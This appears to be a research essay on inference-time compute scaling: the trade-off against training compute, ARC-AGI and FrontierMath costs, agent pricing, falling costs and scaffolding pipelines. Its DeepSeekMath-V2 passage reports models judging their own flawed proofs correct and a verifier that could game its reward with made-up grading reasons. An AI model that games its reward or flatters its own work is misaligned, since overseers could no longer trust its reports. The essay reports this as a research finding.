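The match with Hex is partly luck. Each of Ruiloba Portilla's training-compute groups spans a factor of about three, so a model in one group may have had from 3 to 30 times the training compute of a model in the other. ρ would be 2.3 if the ratio were 3 and 0.8 if it were 30. Averaging over ten models makes these extremes unlikely, but he acknowledges that public data are scarce when divided this finely.

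He also counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rough rule that the compute for one pass through a model is close to the square root of its training compute. By that rule, the smaller models' tokens would each take about a third as much compute, so 14 times as many tokens would take 4.5 times as much compute. Models vary a good deal around this rule, so the true figure could be higher, but the token count probably overstates the extra compute a smaller model needs.

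A harder problem is that the data are observational. Nobody trained the same model twice with different amounts of compute. The models with the most training compute also tend to come from richer companies with better data and more experienced researchers, and newer models differ from older ones in method as well as size. These differences may explain part of the apparent effect of training compute. The data could also understate the effect, since a recent small model benefits from methods that a large model from 2024 lacked. The data cannot show what would happen if a developer cut its own training run by a factor of ten.

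### Two models released on the same day

Two open-weight models that OpenAI released together in August 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, remove much of that difficulty. Their names give their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train and the smaller one almost ten times fewer. Ruiloba Portilla uses a ratio of 9. Both models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, which adjust the length of their chains of thought.

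The table gives percentage scores, without tools, at the lowest and highest settings. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software issues.

| Benchmark | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
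| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

On the AIME, the smaller model nearly matched the larger one's best score by reasoning at length, averaging more than 20,000 tokens per problem. It also came close on software issues. On GPQA Diamond, it beat the larger model's score at low reasoning effort but fell well short of its score at high effort. On MMLU and HealthBench, the smaller model at its highest setting scored below the larger model at its lowest, so extra inference did not make up for the difference in training at any setting tested.

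OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge questions to its size. Looking things up can make up for some of that weakness. On Humanity's Last Exam, the smaller model at the high setting scored 10.9% and the larger one scored 14.9%. When both could search the web and run Python code, they scored 17.3% and 19.0%.

Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model gained for a given proportional increase in tokens. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, where a model handles simulated customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, and he suggests that the smaller one can already do well on easier tasks. He estimated each model's gain from only two settings, low and high, and the ratio between the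 gains becomes very large whenever the smaller model hardly improves, so the 5.15 should not be taken as a general measure of the larger model's advantage. On AIME, the larger model had little room left to improve, which makes the smaller model's catching up look more impressive than it might on a harder exam.

Theoretical work suggests why inference may be a poorer substitute for training on hard problems. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* studies a simplified model of learning in which, with more training, fewer problems defeat almost every attempt and extra attempts improve results faster. In that model, the best use of a fixed budget is to keep training until further training no longer makes extra attempts more effective. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a different simplified model and finds that extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the system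 that scores the attempts is reliable, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

### Can inference lift a model by three orders of magnitude?

To illustrate his rule, Ord wrote that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. The example worries regulators because they use training compute to decide which models to watch.

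At a rate of 0.7, four orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.8 orders of pre-training, which makes the model equivalent to one pre-trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Jones's rate implies that replacing the full three orders takes about 3,400 times as much inference. The rate in Ord's later essay, where 1,000 times the inference equals 100 times the training, implies about 32,000 times as much. For tasks with answers that are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson's figures imply something like 100,000 times.

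These differences matter less than the shared assumption that the sloping part of the curve is long enough. Villalobos and Atkinson expected a trade of three orders of magnitude only where a program can check the answers. For other tasks they expected about one, or two to three when a developer combines techniques. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also puts the usable range at a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond it.

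Ord says the main limitation is that gains from inference plateau, and that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute. He argues that companies are quickly finding ways to push the plateaus back. He cites a chart of results on ARC Prize's visual puzzles in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without performance levelling off.

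The chart is weak evidence for his example because it mixes several models. The versions of o1 scored from 25% to 32%, and the two settings of o3 scored 76% and 88%. Most of the increase is between o1 and o3, which were trained differently. The chart does not show one model improving steadily over a 10,000-fold increase in its own inference compute, which it would need to do to support the example.

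The newer evidence also points towards an earlier plateau, at least for a single run. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to longer runs in every benchmark and period studied, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reach higher scores at large budgets. Neither result rules out the jump in every setting. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated attempts with a checker, where Villalobos and Atkinson thought the largest trades were possible. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that makes 10,000 attempts at a formal proof might do as well as a much larger model making one, but this would not show that the smaller model matches the larger one in general. By October 2025, Ord had added that larger models can scale up their inference too, and that the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most compute.

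### What a developer with a smaller model can buy

A developer that trains with a tenth of the frontier's compute can probably match a frontier model's ordinary answers on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks of moderate difficulty by using 10 to 30 times as many tokens. Its model must have had enough reinforcement learning to reason at length, but that is the inexpensive part of training if Ord's estimate is right.

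The developer can also plan for heavy inference before it trains. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* examines how to choose a model's size when the compute budget for answering is known. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and generating one token takes about two operations per parameter. With 140 billion operations for each token of an answer, a developer can run a 70-billion-parameter model once or a 7-billion-parameter model ten times. For the same training compute, the smaller model can also learn from ten times as much text. At every training budget in the paper, the best choice was to train a smaller model on more text than the standard rule for a single answer recommends, and to sample it more than once.

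Developers have already been moving this way. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that models are shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that the standard rule recommends. He also cites research by Huang and colleagues, which found that below a critical size, a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks however much data it sees. If a developer makes a model too small, its performance plateaus at a low level that more inference compute cannot raise.

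HealthBench and MMLU scores suggest that extra inference does not give a model broad knowledge, although search tools help with published facts. Extra inference also does not give a smaller developer a lead, since the frontier developer can use just as many extra tokens on its own model. A smaller developer can match the frontier model's performance with little inference, but usually not its performance with maximum inference.

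The amount of inference needed to keep up also rises if the gap in training compute widens. At a ρ of 1.2, a developer on a flat budget that falls behind by a factor of about 3.3 a year would have to roughly quadruple its inference per task each year, reaching about 300 times the original amount after four years. That is near the upper end of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for tasks whose answers can't be checked easily, even when a developer combines several techniques.

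## What the high-compute results cost per task

A 300-fold increase in inference raises the cost of a ten-cent answer to $30 and the cost of a $26 answer to nearly $8,000. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, try an unreleased version of o3. The cheaper setting cost roughly $26 per puzzle, and the more expensive one cost thousands of dollars. The expensive setting has since become a standard example in arguments about who can afford inference scaling.

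### The o3 preview

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first benchmark, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 competition.

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles and 400 public ones. OpenAI chose the two compute settings, which differed in how many attempts o3 made at each puzzle.

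| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Listed cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unpublished | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 unpublished | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

On the unpublished puzzles, each attempt took about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts of the same length. ARC Prize's figure of 172 times as much compute is close to the ratio of attempts, 1,024 to 6. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 minutes to 13.8, presumably because OpenAI ran many attempts in parallel. OpenAI did not explain how it chose the final answer, but ARC Prize guessed that a second model scored the attempts.

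Ord calculated that the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at the high setting, close to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The low setting cost about five times as much as a person and the high setting about 900 times as much, and neither matched the two human testers.

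### Three prices for the same run

The o3 preview was not for sale, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other models. At the high setting, it used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize first estimated the cost at around $3,000 per puzzle, or a little over $50 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to o1-pro's price, which raised the estimate to roughly $30,000. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the current estimate of $4,560.

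The table's row for the public puzzles at the low setting seems not to have been updated in the last revision. At $80 per million tokens, the 111 million tokens used would cost $8,880, or about $22 a puzzle. The table lists $167 a puzzle, which implies about $600 per million. At that price, the high setting on the unpublished puzzles would cost about $34,000 a puzzle, which fits the March 2025 estimate, so the row probably still uses the o1-pro price.

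*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, also uses an old price. It puts the 75.7% result at $200 a puzzle, which is what the tokens cost at $600 per million. At that price, running the low setting on the 100 unpublished puzzles would have cost about $20,000, twice the cost limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, where the low setting took first place.

The estimates differ by a factor of ten even though the computation was the same. They are also based on list prices, which include any profit OpenAI makes, so the run may have cost OpenAI much less.

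Customers could not have bought the 87.5% result even for $456,000, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different and smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At high, it failed to complete many of the puzzles, so ARC Prize published no score. OpenAI had trained the preview model, which scored 87.5%, on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and said it had not directly trained the released model on any of them. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from this difference in training and how much from the released model's smaller size.

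### What ten times the money buys

The high setting gained 11.8 points for 172 times the compute, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase (11.8 / log₁₀ 172). If two actors run this model and one spends ten times as much on each puzzle, the one spending more solves about five more puzzles in a hundred.

At the low-compute setting, OpenAI's model solved about 76 puzzles for $2,680, or $35 each. The high-compute setting solved about 12 more for an additional $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each, and cut the share of unsolved puzzles by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If another 172-fold increase in compute halved that share again, to about 6%, it would cost around $780,000 per puzzle attempted, although two data points are too few to establish a curve.

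A buyer who ran the low setting first, then the high setting only on the 24 or so tasks it failed, would pay about $113,000 instead of $456,000. This works only if the buyer can tell which answers were wrong. A solver can test a proposed rule on the example pairs, but a rule that fits them may still give the wrong final grid.

Results from more recent models show how much the gain from extra spending depends on the starting level of spending. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, at several reasoning settings. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of puzzles in the same format as ARC-AGI-1.

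| Model and benchmark | Cheaper run | More expensive run | Increase in spending | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1, unpublished | 75.7% at $26 | 87.5% at $4,560 | 172 times | 5.3 |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1, public | 82.8% at $22 | 91.5% at $1,900 | 86 times | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-1, low to max | 88.0% at $0.67 | 92.5% at $2.33 | 3.5 times | 8 |
| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2, low to medium | 62.2% at $1.68 | 71.7% at $2.39 | 1.4 times | 62 |
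| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2, medium to high | 71.7% at $2.39 | 72.1% at $2.74 | 1.1 times | 7 |

The 62-point gain in the fourth row came from spending 71 cents more per puzzle, and the next 35 cents added less than half a point. Gains this large come at low spending levels that almost anyone can afford. An actor who can pay $1,000 per puzzle has an advantage only in the range where each tenfold increase in spending adds a few points, and it disappears at the top of the scoring scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both its high and maximum settings, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

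Higher settings can also waste money on easy puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, the version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### When only the first success counts

A lead of five percentage points is small if the puzzles are a sample of everyday work, but it can decide the outcome when only one actor can win, as in the race to be first to prove a theorem or find a flaw in a widely used program.

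Suppose two actors use the same model on the same problem, each attempt has the same small chance of success, and the richer actor makes ten attempts for every one the poorer makes. The richer actor will succeed first about 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. At the 172-fold ratio of the o3 test, it would succeed first more than 99% of the time. The two actors' average benchmark scores might still differ by only a few points, because a benchmark gives both full credit for every problem that both solve.

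Open mathematical problems come close to this case. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the ones he thought were both important and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier is nearly perfect.

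Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, disproving one statement for $218 and proving another for $247, each in about 15 or 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's whole run cost roughly $20,000, and the same limits allowed about as much spending on each of the other models, so at this budget the choice of model mattered more than the money.

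The researchers then kept trying with Astra, using larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts they spent over $220,000 and solved five problems, including the first two.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

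Spending eleven times as much raised the share of problems solved from 3% to 7%. This return is close to the o3 preview's, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the extra attempts followed no fixed plan. Every successful run on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped it early. More attempts at the original budget might not have solved these problems.

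No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but total spending was about $44,000 per solved problem because Astra failed on 63 other problems. A mathematician who already suspected that problem 74 had a counterexample could have found one for under $300. An actor without that knowledge has to pay for the failures too, and a rich actor can try every problem on the list.

The Lean requirement makes these costs higher than they would be for the mathematics alone. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page written proof. Translating that proof into Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

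Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists solutions to 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems as of 29 October 2026. Many came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs at once that month. In September, Epoch AI had complained that AI companies disclose little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results, including how much inference they use. If a company spends millions of dollars on finding proofs, outsiders can see the results but can't calculate the cost per problem.

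### The same ARC-AGI-1 score in later models

The o3 preview's score soon became much cheaper to match.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
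| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The two November figures come from the forum post that used the old o3 price, and the post's cost for Deep Think is a guess. The December figure comes from an ARC Prize announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. ARC Prize calculated that efficiency had improved 390-fold within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes ARC Prize's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model beat the o3 preview's high setting at about 1/8,800 of its cost, and at about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people.

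The size of the fall in cost depends on the starting point. ARC Prize calculated a 390-fold fall in a year from the high setting, but most of that came from no longer making 1,024 attempts at every puzzle. Between the two results near 75%, the cost fell about 53-fold in eleven months. The 390-fold figure would also have been about 260-fold if ARC Prize had kept its first price estimate of $3,000.

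Some of the improvement may also be specific to these puzzles. ARC Prize's testing software sends each grid as rows of numbers and does not mention ARC or colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the correct colours in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material, and believes developers are overfitting to the benchmark, deliberately or not. Costs would likely fall less for a buyer with a new kind of problem.

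### Agents that cost as much as people

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimates what AI agents cost per hour of human work by dividing the cost of a task by its length in human hours. It draws on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person needs. METR runs each agent well past the point where more tokens help, so its total spending overstates the cost of reaching that horizon. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with spending.

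A human software engineer on this chart costs at least $120 an hour. The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Longer tasks cost more per hour. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. At its limit, on 1.5-hour tasks that it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. Spending rose about 24-fold while the task became 2.7 times as long, so ten times the money roughly doubled the length of task that GPT-5 could handle. With human workers, ten times the money buys about ten times as many hours. Further along the curve, at what Ord treats as the start of the plateau, a tenfold increase in spending lengthens the task by only about a quarter.

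Agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the progress METR measures depends partly on unsustainable growth in inference, and that practical use will fall increasingly behind the measured progress. He acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that METR may have overestimated OpenAI's prices by several times.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating every increase in tokens as inference scaling. An agent that writes a program ten times as long will use more tokens even if it is just as efficient. Ord's hourly measure accounts for this by dividing by the length of the task, but a chart of cost per task does not.

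### Prices for a fixed result

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI pointed out that all the models in his analysis were among the best available at release. His data therefore show what a new capability costs when it first appears, but not how quickly it gets cheaper afterwards. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Costs fall because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer tokens, and chips improve.

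Epoch AI's main example is the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to do this in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also doubts its earlier estimate that costs fell 9- to 900-fold a year, because that estimate left out reasoning models and was probably more vulnerable to models that had trained on the test questions.

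Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar rate using more data. They compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, which, unlike token prices, accounts for newer models' longer answers. Among models that no cheaper model matched, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond and the AIME fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Across all models, the fall was almost a factor of two smaller. They think this is because many developers optimise for other things, such as speed.

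They also found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. This fits Ord's account, since the best score costs more each year, while last year's best score becomes much cheaper to match.

In July, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, at an average cost of $1.54 a task. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got the same score for $0.58 a task, at a discounted price that runs until the end of the year. But Gemini 3.8 Flash also cost about 40% more per task than the model it replaced, mainly because it wrote more tokens and took more turns.

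Benchmark prices can understate what a capability costs. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle in use than their scores suggest, and that below some size a model may not work well as a general agent. In November 2026, it tested six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

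### How long a small actor has to wait

If a result costs C today, a small actor can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, then the wait in years is

t = log(C / B) / log(f)

If the cost of a result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a result that costs ten times the budget becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. One that costs a hundred times the budget takes two to three years, and one that costs a thousand times the budget takes three to a little over four. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can first copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the faster rate, the same task would cost $500 two years later.

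The cost of matching the $4,560 result on ARC-AGI-1 fell by more than 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, it would have taken about three years to reach the $5 a task that ARC Prize paid people. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the result for 52 cents a task a little over one year later. By August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 27 billion parameters, had matched the 87.5% score, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

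Small models become able to do new kinds of tasks later than large models do. ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in its series, puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions. In autumn 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% on it, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model the same company released nine days later, scored 2.8%. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

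A shortage of chips could also lengthen the wait. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that demand from agents will raise the price of the most capable models and that most users will shift to smaller ones. It also predicts that efficiency will improve fast enough for those smaller models to soon match today's best. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

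Richer actors benefit from the same price cuts and can spend the savings on harder tasks. An actor with a tenth of the budget therefore stays about 12 to 17 months behind while prices keep falling at this rate. That delay is often tolerable for programming help or routine analysis, but it is much worse when a prize can be won only once. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, the $44,000 it spent per solved Erdős problem would fall to $4,400 in about 12 to 17 months, but a quarter of the problems on its list were solved within three months of Epoch AI choosing them.

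## What a small team can do with someone else's model

A team that cannot wait a year or more for prices to fall can use extra inference compute on a model someone else trained. It can rent a closed model through an API or download and run an open-weight model. These options differ in the equipment required and in who can stop the team.

### Renting through an API

Renting takes no more hardware than an ordinary computer. The developer charges one price for the tokens the model reads and a higher one for those it writes. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), an item from a Chinese technology news site, gives these list prices for October 2026:

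| Model | Weights | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | $2 | $10 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | open | $0.44 | $0.87 |

At these prices, 100,000 tokens of reasoning cost $5 from Astra, $1 from Argon and about 9 cents from MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. A thousand such attempts at one problem would cost $5,000, $1,000 or $87.

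IT之家 also reports the models' ratings on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Argon has 1,525 points and MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1,480. By the standard formula for such ratings, voters prefer Argon's answer about 56% of the time. A buyer has little reason to pay eleven times as much for Argon on everyday questions, but these votes are a poor guide to success on hard tasks.

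### Running open weights

A team that runs its own copy of a model needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes, which a small company can easily rent. DeepSeek's large models have about 670 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need nine such chips. Suppliers usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so the team needs two servers, or sixteen chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the two servers cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month, even when idle.

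The same $48 buys 55 million output tokens at MiMo's price. A team would have to generate more than 15,000 tokens per second around the clock before its own servers became cheaper. Most small teams therefore do better with a hosting company, which keeps its chips busy by running the model for many customers. If one host refuses a customer, others can offer the same model. Ord points out that inference, unlike a large pre-training run, doesn't need one enormous data centre, so more companies can supply it.

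A team that wants to keep its questions private has to pay for its own chips, and it may not be able to get them. In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht argues that countries without large computing clusters can no longer rely on importing models, because they couldn't run them long enough to get the best results. They also can't stockpile inference the way they could stockpile oil. He expects costs to eventually fall enough to make these countries less dependent on others for computing power.

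### Two scaffolds on rented models

A scaffold is software that organises a model's repeated attempts and checks. Poetiq, a startup, announced on 20 November 2025 that its scaffold had raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of visual puzzles. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes a loop in which the model proposes a solution, criticises it, refines it and checks the result. Poetiq didn't retrain the model and says the scaffold can adapt to a new one within hours.

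ARC Prize confirmed the result on unpublished puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% alone at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% at about $31 with a scaffold built by the startup Poetiq. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compares this with Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own high-compute version, which solved 45% at $77.16. Poetiq's system solved more puzzles at about 40% of the price.

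OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within four weeks of Poetiq's announcement. The Pro version solved 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle, and the ordinary version at its highest reasoning setting solved 52.9% at $1.90, a sixteenth of Poetiq's cost. Poetiq then ran GPT-5.2 in its scaffold. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the combination solved 75% of the public puzzles for less than $8 each.

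Johan Land, an independent researcher, built his system alone over several months, using AI tools to help design it and write the code. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, 21 with GPT-5.2, seven with Gemini 3 and one with Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts receive the puzzle as text and others as a picture, and some write a program to solve it. If the first eight largely agree, the system skips the rest. Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each sees every attempt, including the reasoning, and names the two answers it considers most likely. The benchmark allows two guesses, so the system submits the two answers with the most support.

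The system uses judges because, on the hardest puzzles, most attempts make the same mistake. On one puzzle, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The judges included the right answer among their guesses, but a majority vote would have missed it. Across the 167 test grids in the public set, the system solved seven more with judges than it would have with a vote, and the judges accounted for 13% of the total cost. At least one attempt was right on 144 grids, but the system solved only 128.

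On the unpublished puzzles, ARC Prize measured 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, or about $4,700 for the full set of 120. Land's own run on the public puzzles scored 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle. Each figure comes from a single run, and with 120 puzzles the standard error from chance is about four points, but his lead over GPT-5.2 Pro was nearly nineteen. He gained 20 points over ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest setting for about 20 times the money, or roughly 15 points per tenfold increase in spending. Poetiq's first result implies about the same rate. The o3 preview gained only about five points per tenfold increase on ARC-AGI-1, but it was already much nearer the top of the scale.

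ARC Prize announced Land's score on 3 February 2026. Nine days later, a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, which ARC Prize verified, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Land had submitted his system on 15 December, so it was probably the best available for about two months, but its score was unofficial for most of that time.

According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Gemini 3.1 Pro soon solved 77.1% of the puzzles at $0.96 each, a fortieth of Land's cost, with no outside scaffold. On a separate group of tests, it used about as many tokens as its predecessor, which suggests that it improved through better training rather than longer answers.

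This had happened before. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang had each built a scaffold that improves candidate solutions over many rounds, with Berman's solutions written in plain English and Pang's in Python. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* notes that Gemini 3 scored far higher than both on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025.

### Olympiad proofs

A scaffold for proofs written in ordinary language has to use a model to verify them, because a proof, unlike a puzzle's rule, comes with no examples to test it on.

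*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline built for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best high-school students. A model writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. A second prompt makes the model act as a strict examiner, which lists errors and gaps without trying to fix them. The model corrects the proof using that list, and the examiner checks it again. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the examiner five times.

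Part of the gain comes from getting around a limit on reasoning length. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per reply, and it almost always used them all on the first draft without finishing the problem. Each further call gives it up to 32,768 more.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. In an earlier test by MathArena, an independent testing project, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its best, and the models scored 32%, 21% and 38% respectively. MathArena also ran the pipeline on a university contest that took place after Huang and Yang published their code. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone, and would have placed third among 434 human contestants.

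At Argon's October 2026 price of $10 per million output tokens, using the full reasoning allowance costs 33 cents per call, so a run of 30 calls would cost about $10. A hard problem may need many runs. Still, two academics without a model of their own had matched the level Google was advertising for its own system. They gained no lead, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ByteDance all announced strong results on the same problems.

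In November 2025, DeepSeek published an open-weight model that could do this work without relying on another model to grade its proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and judge it in the same reply tends to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily finds flaws. The team used reinforcement learning to train a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had graded, then rewarded the proof-writing model for both correct proofs and admitting its own errors. They also trained a model to check whether the flaws a verifier reported were real, because a verifier could otherwise earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for made-up reasons.

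For the hardest problems, the researchers used far more computation. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its checks, preferably ones that found faults, and writes a new proof from each pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

The first round takes 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,160 replies. Each later round produces 512 new proofs, and if each gets 64 checks, that adds 33,280 replies. A problem that needs all 16 rounds of revision would take more than half a million. If a reply averages 10,000 tokens, a problem that needs only the first round would use about 42 million tokens, somewhat less than the o3 preview used per puzzle at its high setting, and one that needs every round would use 5.4 billion. At the $1.20 per million output tokens that IT之家 lists for DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash,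 that is between $50 and $6,400 per problem. These costs depend heavily on the average length of a reply.

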